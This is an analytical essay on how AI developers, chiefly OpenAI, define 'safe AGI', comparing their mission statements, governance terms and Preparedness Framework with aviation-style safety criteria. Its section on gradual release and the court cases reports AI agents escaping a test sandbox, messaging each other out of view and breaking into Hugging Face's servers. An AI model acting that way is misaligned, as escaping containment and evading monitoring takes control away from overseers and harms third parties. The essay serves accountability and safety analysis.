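# How AI developers define "safe AGI", and the criteria their definitions leave out

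## What a safety criterion has to say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, say they intend to build it, and the developers of the most advanced models generally add that they will make it safe. They tend to explain "safe" by describing an outcome. For example, OpenAI's mission, according to its 2018 Charter, is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

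That is a goal people can agree with and work toward, but nobody could use it to stop the release of a model. It doesn't specify how much better off each person has to be, compared with what, or by when. Nor does it specify whether a large gain for most people makes up for a serious loss to some.

A safety criterion is a stated condition that a system or its developer can meet or fail. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a useful test for limits on risk: several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has exceeded the limit. Aviation has criteria of this kind, which a manufacturer can fail. A failure that would bring down a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which the US regulator takes to mean about once in a billion flight hours.

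### Benefit, alignment, control and safety

Public statements about safe AGI conflate four ideas. Benefit means people are better off with the system than without it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways.

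Engineers define safety in terms of harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international bodies for people who draft technical standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment.

Any one of the four properties can hold while the other three fail. Suppose a criminal group trains a model to break into hospital networks and lets it copy itself onto machines that nobody can reach. If the model pursues exactly what the group intends, it is aligned with the group but has none of the other three properties. A hospital has only control if it can switch off a diagnostic model at any moment but leaves it running while the model departs from its instructions and harms patients. Now suppose a chess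 program has a bug that makes it throw games away, and it has been copied onto thousands of old computers from which its author cannot recall it. The program is safe, but it is useless, it does the opposite of what its author intended, and nobody can switch it off.

A system that meets only the benefit criterion is the hardest case to picture, and perhaps the most realistic. For example, a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and can no longer withdraw it. The model helps millions of researchers but, against the developer's intention, also gives out recipes for toxins. The risk may be intolerable even if the world gains on balance.

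Alignment and safety are especially easy to confuse. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers have treated meeting a system's intent as a safety measure, when engineers would call it a system requirement. Her example is a self-driving car, which has to get into the right lane before a turn. A car that gets there by forcing another driver to brake hard has still met that requirement. Under a separate safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Evidence that the car reliably reaches its lane does not show whether it meets the safety requirement.

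Khlaaf argues that complex systems produce hazards nobody foresaw even when they meet well-meant specifications, so someone has to look for those hazards. She is anticipating the objection that a properly aligned car would not cut anyone up, because good intentions include not hurting bystanders. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that an aligned system may be unable to do what its developer intends, and that alignment to a developer with harmful aims makes a system more dangerous.

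Control and alignment are more closely related. Uuk and colleagues hold that robust alignment to the developer is sufficient for control, since a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. They hold that it isn't necessary, because developers might contain an unaligned system with strong enough safeguards. The claim that alignment is sufficient seems to depend on the developer wanting to keep control, which the criminal group above did not.

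A promise of "human control" is incomplete unless the developer says who will have control, and over what. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that writers on the subject often don't define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so control has more to do with people's lives than with machines. For example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry even after a great harvest. By this definition, a company could keep a working off switch while the public lost control of things it cares about.

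Developers sometimes separate these ideas. OpenAI's *Our principles*, from April 2026, lists "alignment, safety, or societal problems" as separate items that the company may need to have "sufficiently solved" before going further, but gives no measure of "sufficiently".

The ISO/IEC guide advises drafters to replace the word "safe" with the objective wherever they can, because the public tends to take it to mean protection from every hazard, which no product offers. For example, it prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering". A developer that followed this advice would have to state what its AGI is supposed to be safe from.

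### The six elements

Naming the harm is only the beginning. For a developer to be able to fail a criterion, someone has to settle six things:

1. The harm: what must not happen, and to whom.
2. The measure: the quantity or observation that tracks the harm.
3. The limit: the point at which an acceptable result becomes an unacceptable one.
4. The evidence: what the developer has to produce to show that it is within the limit.
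5. The checker: who examines that evidence, and whether they have the power to refuse.
6. The consequence of failure: what the developer must then do, or stop doing.

Two of these look technical but are not. One is the choice of which harms count, which even specialists dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what the field covers. It argues that AI safety should address every harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, whereas in practice many researchers and organisations concentrate on catastrophes from future systems. Two developers can therefore both promise safety but mean protection from different harms.

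The limit is a value judgement too. ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". A laboratory's ability to estimate a risk gives it no special authority to decide how much risk is tolerable.

### A worked case: the failure of a large aircraft

A company that wants to sell a new type of airliner in the United States needs a type certificate, an approval of the design, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One of the rules it must satisfy, section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards, requires that any catastrophic failure condition in the aircraft's systems be extremely improbable. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular for manufacturers, gives the details that the rule leaves out.

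The harm is a failure condition that would cause multiple fatalities, meaning two or more, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The measure is the average probability per flight hour, which is the number of times the condition is likely to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. The limit is a probability on the order of 1 × 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less. A second, non-numerical limit is that no single failure may lead to catastrophe. As evidence, the manufacturer supplies safety analyses, backed where necessary by ground, flight or simulator tests, and justifies its assumptions and data. The FAA is the checker, and it issues the certificate only if it finds that the design complies.

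The limits are looser for lesser harms. A "hazardous" condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, must occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and a "major" one no more than about once in 100,000.

The billion has a traceable origin. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains it, failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours. The objective for new designs was to improve on that record, with fewer than one in 10 million. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each of them gets a hundredth of the allowance:

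10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

So behind a very exact-looking limit stand an accident record, a decision to do better, and a round guess at the number 100.

The FAA treats meeting the figure as "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence that a design complies. A calculation alone is generally not enough, because the analysis is uncertain. The agency does not think anyone can yet assign probabilities to flight crew errors. For emergency exits and lighting, it dropped probabilities because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and it instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

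The number does not carry over to AI, at least not directly. Khlaaf points out that the methods engineers use for hardware assume parts that fail at random and at measurable rates, while software fails systematically, through faults in its design. Aviation has the same difficulty. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a planned effort to find and correct errors, and expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage. The FAA could not calculate a probability for these systems but still wrote requirements that a manufacturer could fail to meet, and that approach does carry over to AI.

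### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The aircraft figure is a risk threshold, a limit on how likely or how large a harm may be. AI developers instead mostly use capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on dangerous abilities.

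*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of risk thresholds and capability thresholds. In its example of a risk threshold, an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold for the same danger would describe what the model can do, such as carry out a certain kind of attack unaided, without specifying the damage.

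Developers prefer to test ability because they can measure it directly. A team can give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well the targets defend themselves, so the same score can mean very different amounts of danger.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in limits on risk. Such limits are expressed in terms the public cares about, make different dangers comparable, and fix the acceptable level in advance, before a company has a finished model and a strong reason to find its risk acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a limit on estimated risk gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. They recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. A developer first sets a risk threshold, then maps the ways a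 model could lead to the harm, and uses this to work out the level of ability at which the risk would pass the threshold without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer relies mainly on it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

This seems a sensible division of labour, provided the developer does the first step. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that companies would accept. Without such a limit, outsiders can use a capability threshold to tell when safeguards will be applied, but not how much danger may remain afterwards. Deciding whether to go ahead requires a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for when the remaining risk is low enough. British nuclear regulators publish theirs. They call a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable"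 if it is above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the harsher objection that measures of capability, like measures of alignment, miss the hazards that arise when a system does exactly what its makers specified. This fairly describes what the tests cover, but they still have some use, since a model that cannot help design a pathogen poses little risk of that particular harm.

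### Competing definitions of AGI

A promise about AGI also needs a point at which it starts to apply, and developers do not agree on what AGI is. *AGI*, a short overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, traces an early definition to a 1997 paper on international security. That definition covered systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in any military or industrial operation that would otherwise need it. Since then, Google DeepMind researchers have proposed five levels of AGI, and others have suggested economic markers such as $100 billion in profits.

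OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition includes no test, and anyone applying it would have to decide which work counts, how much of it is "most", and which humans to compare the systems with. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, another page on OpenAI's website, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and economic value.

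Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace such phrases with a score. For them a system counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They took a standard psychological model of human intelligence, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and drew from it ten broad abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
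- mathematics
- reasoning on new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. Graders assess each ability with tasks adapted from tests for people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both.

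The total depends on which kind of average is used. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) observes that an extreme weakness in one faculty usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and it recalculates the scores under a range of averages. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its results is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a single total can hide such a gap and recommend reporting all ten results.

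*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for its tests and precise comparison group, but notes that the definition omits autonomous action and does not specify whether performing tasks on request is enough. A system that worked only when prompted might therefore score 100% and still fail to meet OpenAI's requirement that AGI be "highly autonomous".

Both definitions measure ability, not safety. A developer could use either one to establish that it had built AGI without learning anything about who might get hurt. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, as a separate kind of system that could arrive before or after AGI. If a developer's promise of safety took effect only at AGI, it would not cover a Pandemic AI that came first.

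## OpenAI's mission: benefit to all of humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and has since described its mission in tax returns, a charter and several essays. The promise to benefit humanity appears in all of them, but the wording on safety has changed much more than that promise has.

### The early tax filings

American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which asks them to describe their mission briefly. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024. He notes that these answers carry some legal weight, because the tax authority can use them to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

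| Tax years | What OpenAI wrote about safety |
|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | It wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | Its goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, and its mission is to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Nothing |

In OpenAI's filings, "safe" at first described technology that the world would build with OpenAI's help, and from 2021 it described OpenAI's own products. OpenAI doesn't explain in any of the filings what would make the technology unsafe, so they contain none of the six elements of a criterion. Through 2023 OpenAI also described itself in them as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which addresses one motive for taking risks but doesn't limit the risks.

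### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI's Charter commits the company to doing "the research required to make AGI safe" and to persuading other developers to use that research, but it doesn't define "safe". It does name two harms, though very broad ones, when it promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power".

The Charter also contains the closest thing to a testable commitment in any of OpenAI's mission documents. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with no time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

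This stop-and-assist promise has a measure (the other project's chance of success within two years), a limit (one half) and a consequence (OpenAI stops competing and helps). But OpenAI didn't specify what evidence would be used, or who would estimate the chance and decide whether the other project was value-aligned and safety-conscious. Presumably OpenAI would have judged both itself, and a company has obvious reasons to doubt that a rival is both ahead of it and trustworthy. The one-half figure is also an illustration rather than a rule, because OpenAI qualified it with the words "typical" and "might be".

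The promise is also limited because it governs how OpenAI behaves in a race but sets no condition for the resulting system. OpenAI could keep the promise fully, and the other project could still build something dangerous.

### The 2023 call for public standards

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) is much more specific about what could go wrong. It lists misuse, "drastic accidents" and disruption of society, and says OpenAI will "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning as if they threatened humanity's survival. It also warns that a misaligned superintelligence, or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, could do grievous harm to the world.

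OpenAI then asked for several of the missing elements. It wanted independent audits before developers released new systems and perhaps, at some point, outside review before they started training them. It thought the most advanced projects might have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power they used. It also called for public standards for when to stop a training run, when a model is safe to release, and when to withdraw a model already in use.

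These are the right decisions to write standards for, and a standard for each would have made "safe" a test that a developer could fail. But OpenAI didn't propose what the standards should contain. The only quantity in the essay is the ratio of safety progress to capability progress, which OpenAI said should increase. It gave no units for either, and even a measurable increase wouldn't show that a particular model was safe enough.

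OpenAI also pointed to its structure as a protection. The nonprofit could override the for-profit side, and a cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI has since removed, was meant to give the company less reason to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

### Safety as a practice

In 2025 the company published a definition. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". It sorts failures into three groups:

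- Human misuse, such as phishing, censorship and personalised propaganda.
- Misaligned AI, whose behaviour departs from human values, instructions or intent, and which might undermine human control.
- Societal disruption, such as rising inequality or an advantage for authoritarian states.

This is a fuller account of the harms than OpenAI had given before, but the definition is weaker than the ISO/IEC one, under which a product is safe only if it is free of intolerable risk. Because OpenAI defines safety as an activity, a company that mitigates some negative impacts meets the definition, however much risk remains.

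OpenAI accepts that a model's risks might one day be "unacceptable even relative to benefits". In that case, it would probably test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools developed by the AI rather than the AI itself. It doesn't say what level of risk would be unacceptable. It refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for deployment criteria. It offers evaluations before and after release as evidence, with some testing by outsiders.

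### The filing that dropped "safely"

OpenAI's tax return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, cut the mission to a single sentence: to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same edit removed the promise about financial return. Every previous filing had contained the word "safe", but only those for 2022 and 2023 had contained "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) incorrectly reported that "safely" had appeared in all of them.

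There is a good case for not reading much into this. The tax form calls for a brief description, and OpenAI had used almost the same words in its 2018 Charter. The company's Articles of Incorporation matter more than a tax form, and they also gave its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", according to *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's first restructuring plan. OpenAI's explanation, which Gioino quotes, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

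Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, interprets the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. The edit alone is weak evidence for that. He makes a stronger, narrower argument that if neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The for-profit side is now a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider interests besides those of its shareholders. But its board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about them (Ebrahim, 2026).

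So the edit probably didn't change what OpenAI intended to do, but it removed a word that an outsider could have cited to the board. How much that matters depends on which other documents bind the board to safety, and two new ones existed by the time the filing appeared.

### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI split into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owns 26% of the company, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees own the rest. The Foundation keeps control through special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors.

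OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and both set conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contain much the same terms on safety:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
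- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and within a year a second director must do the same.
- The company must report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.

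Unlike the Charter's promise, these terms give someone the job of checking, and they set a consequence that applies to OpenAI's own models. The committee can refuse a release, which most safety boards can't do, but it has no published limit for deciding when to refuse. An airliner's manufacturer knows beforehand which rules the design has to meet, whereas Kolter's committee may refuse a model even when it passes. That discretion is valuable against hazards nobody foresaw, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the committee should have refused a model that it let through.

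The first term has a less obvious weakness. The mission that directors must consider is benefit to all of humanity, which is different from safety. A director who sincerely believed that a risky model would do more good than harm could vote to release it and still comply with the rule. This partly supports Ebrahim's complaint about the missing word. However, at least one regulator, the Delaware Department of Justice, reads safety into the mission, describing it as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

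Critics doubted that the committee would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted one of them, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. There is now a little evidence that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September 2026 review of how OpenAI had kept its agreements, cites Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

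The public doesn't know when the committee asked for those delays or why. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff. No annual report had yet appeared. OpenAI did meet the deadline for a second independent director. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners.

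### The 2026 principles

*Our principles*, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in April 2026, spreads responsibility for safety more widely. OpenAI says it must make safe systems and keep working on alignment, but that no laboratory can ensure a good future alone. Its example is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Society would need countermeasures that work against any pathogen, so whether such a model is safe to release depends partly on defences that OpenAI doesn't run. That seems right, but it isn't yet a criterion, because OpenAI doesn't say which defences must be in place before release.

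OpenAI promises to build and deploy AI in a way that "minimizes harm", but this sets no threshold for acceptable harm. The company comes closest to a rule about evidence when it promises "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in. If OpenAI followed this strictly, it would have to show that a model was safe before loosening restrictions on it, rather than leaving critics to show that it was dangerous.

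The 2026 principles are vaguer about when to stop than the 2023 essay. In 2023 OpenAI named three decisions and wanted public standards for each, with independent auditors. In 2026 it expects "periods" in which it will need to work with governments and other developers to sufficiently solve serious problems "before proceeding further". It doesn't say what would start such a period, who would declare it over, or whether "proceeding" means training, release or both. This is a commitment of a sort, and may matter more than an unwritten standard, but it would be difficult to show that OpenAI had broken it.

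Later in the year, OpenAI returned to both parts of the 2023 proposal. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Two weeks later, *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

The principles also leave out the promise to stop and assist, but OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website with the promise intact when Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026. Euronews (2026) compared the principles with the Charter and went further than the documents support when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The restructuring agreements also rely on the Charter. California's memorandum requires the company to publish it as the principles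 it will use to carry out its mission, and Delaware's terms have the company "using" those principles.

So the promise formally stands, but it is weak. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had said little publicly about how it now regards the obligation, and asked what the company had done to prepare for it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI commits to being open about when, how and why its principles change, but doesn't mention this promise. The California Attorney General must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission, but the memorandum has no equivalent rule for edits to the Charter.

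The trigger may no longer be far off. Not For Private Gain reports that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is roughly right, a rival with similarly capable models could well have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could still say that it would build AGI first or that the rival wasn't safety-conscious enough, and no outsider is responsible for checking either claim.

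### Learning safety from gradual release

OpenAI's reason for leaving so much open is its approach of iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, seeing what happens, and using the lessons to make the next one safer. It has made this argument since 2023, most fully in 2025.

OpenAI has changed its mind about how AGI will arrive. It once expected a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. On that view, developers can't practise on AGI before it arrives, so a careful developer treats weak systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use. It now thinks the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, developers can use each system to prepare for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

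OpenAI argues that releasing models lets real users find faults and misuses that testers missed, and gives governments and the public time to adapt while the stakes are fairly low. It says most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so forecasts are a poor substitute for this experience. A limit fixed years ahead might therefore guard against the wrong danger, or block a harmless model, as OpenAI believes its caution over GPT-2 did. The company still accepts criteria but wants to base them on experience, and it says the Preparedness Framework includes a provision for keeping it up to date.

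The history of aviation gives this some support. Regulators based the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners on an accident record, so nobody could have worked it out before there were airliners. But the record existed because society survived each accident, so investigators could examine the wreckage and manufacturers could change the next design. Learning from release depends on surviving failures in this way, so it doesn't work for a failure that kills a large part of the population or leaves nobody able to switch the system off.

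OpenAI accepts that such failures are possible. It lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the risks, and the 2023 essay presents gradual release as a way to "minimize" situations with only one chance to get things right. Releasing weaker models first probably makes those situations rarer. But if a model is the first capable of an irreversible harm, its predecessors weren't capable of it, so experience with them can only suggest how the new model will behave. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive", and in *Our principles* it expects the behaviour of new systems to become "increasingly difficult to predict". If it does, each release will provide less information about the next one.

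The GPT-2 episode is also weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI now calls the worry "misplaced" and credits it with leading to iterative deployment. But a precaution that proves unnecessary for one model may still have been reasonable at the time, and a far more capable model may still need it.

Defenders of gradual release can reply that smaller failures usually come before serious ones and warn of them. An incident in July 2026 partly supports this. AI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain, and OpenAI called the episode a potential "warning shot". The incident was not catastrophic, and OpenAI responded by publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards, which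 is how learning from failure is meant to work.

The same incident exposes two gaps in the argument. First, OpenAI had not released the models. Its fallback for a model too risky to release is to test it in a secure setting, but that setting failed, so a standard that applied only at release would have come too late. Second, people learned little from the warnings until after the attack. Not For Private Gain reports that staff had noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board as early as May, and that in late June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The company took a week to realise that its models were behind the break-in, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

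This suggests that OpenAI's argument supports criteria that can change, rather than permanent limits or no criteria at all. A developer can publish a limit before each training run or release and revise it afterwards in light of the results. For harms that people can recover from, such as a wave of phishing, a rough first limit will do, because the developer can correct it with experience. For irreversible harms, the developer has to set the limit in advance, with a wide margin, because there may be no experience to learn from. In 2023, OpenAI argued for gradual release and called for public stopping standards in the same essay, so it seems to have seen no contradiction between them.

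### The mission in court

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued OpenAI, Altman and others in 2024, accusing them of betraying the company's original mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, giving the court a chance to decide what that mission required. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk presented himself as the defender of the founding safety mission, while the defence argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

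The jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation without ruling on the merits, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The jury found that he had sued too late, and according to Michigan Public (2026), the judge agreed and dismissed the case.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the oversight role the attorneys general had insisted on. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole job.

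A second case, California's suit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, concerns more specific promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that the company takes misalignment seriously (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

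The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. A judge can check a claim about monitoring against records of which monitors were running, but no comparable record exists for a claim about benefit to all of humanity.

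## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI sets out its conditions for releasing a model in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous abilities that it first published in December 2023. The framework is much more specific than the company's mission. It names harms, sets levels of ability that trigger safeguards, and assigns decisions to particular people. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the first model to reach the framework's highest level, and so the first real test of its strictest rules.

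The second version of the framework, from April 2025, applied to Astra. In May, when it published a separate document on complying with new laws in California and the EU, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced Astra's safeguards two days before the release, still linked to the April 2025 text. That version appears to remain in force.

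### What counts as severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other policies. The framework specifies the size of the harm, which none of OpenAI's mission documents did, but not how likely such harm is allowed to be. The rule for airliners specifies both.

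OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible way of causing harm, the harm must be severe, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The danger must also be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three categories that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research.

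The condition about measurement means that dangers that are hard to measure get weaker rules. OpenAI's "Research Categories" include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI studies these abilities, and some of them call for extra analysis, but they have no thresholds of their own.

Version 2 also dropped persuasion, on the grounds that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society had to respond but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook".

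### The High and Critical thresholds

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High would significantly increase an existing danger, and a model at Critical could create a new kind of danger.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a person with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process without people |
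| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or for several months produces new model generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |

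When a model reaches High in any of the three categories, OpenAI must protect it with stronger security controls. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders access. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model widely in-house.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The 2025 text did not specify those safeguards and required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified them.

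Most of these thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful", "reasonably" and "many", so two competent testers could see the same results and disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The threshold for research speed is the exception, because it has a number and a baseline year.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The threshold was 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra scored 56%. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treated it as High for biology.

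Even these numbers involve judgement. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the threshold of 80%. But it refused many questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model, which raised the score to 90%. Astra fell short on all four tests of Critical ability in biology, but OpenAI found it "difficult" to set a threshold for three of them, and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

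The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them with other evidence and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the group examines a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

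OpenAI doesn't specify how much remaining risk is low enough, so the framework has no risk acceptance criterion. A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed version 2 as an improvement but objected that its safeguards sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), however, OpenAI presented version 2 as having "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising a risk means in practice. The framework gives this claim some support. Staff must choose a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, and the suggested measures include how often expert attackers get past the model's refusals. OpenAI may well therefore have numerical limits for individual safeguards, but it chooses them case by case and has published no rule for combining them into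 an overall verdict.

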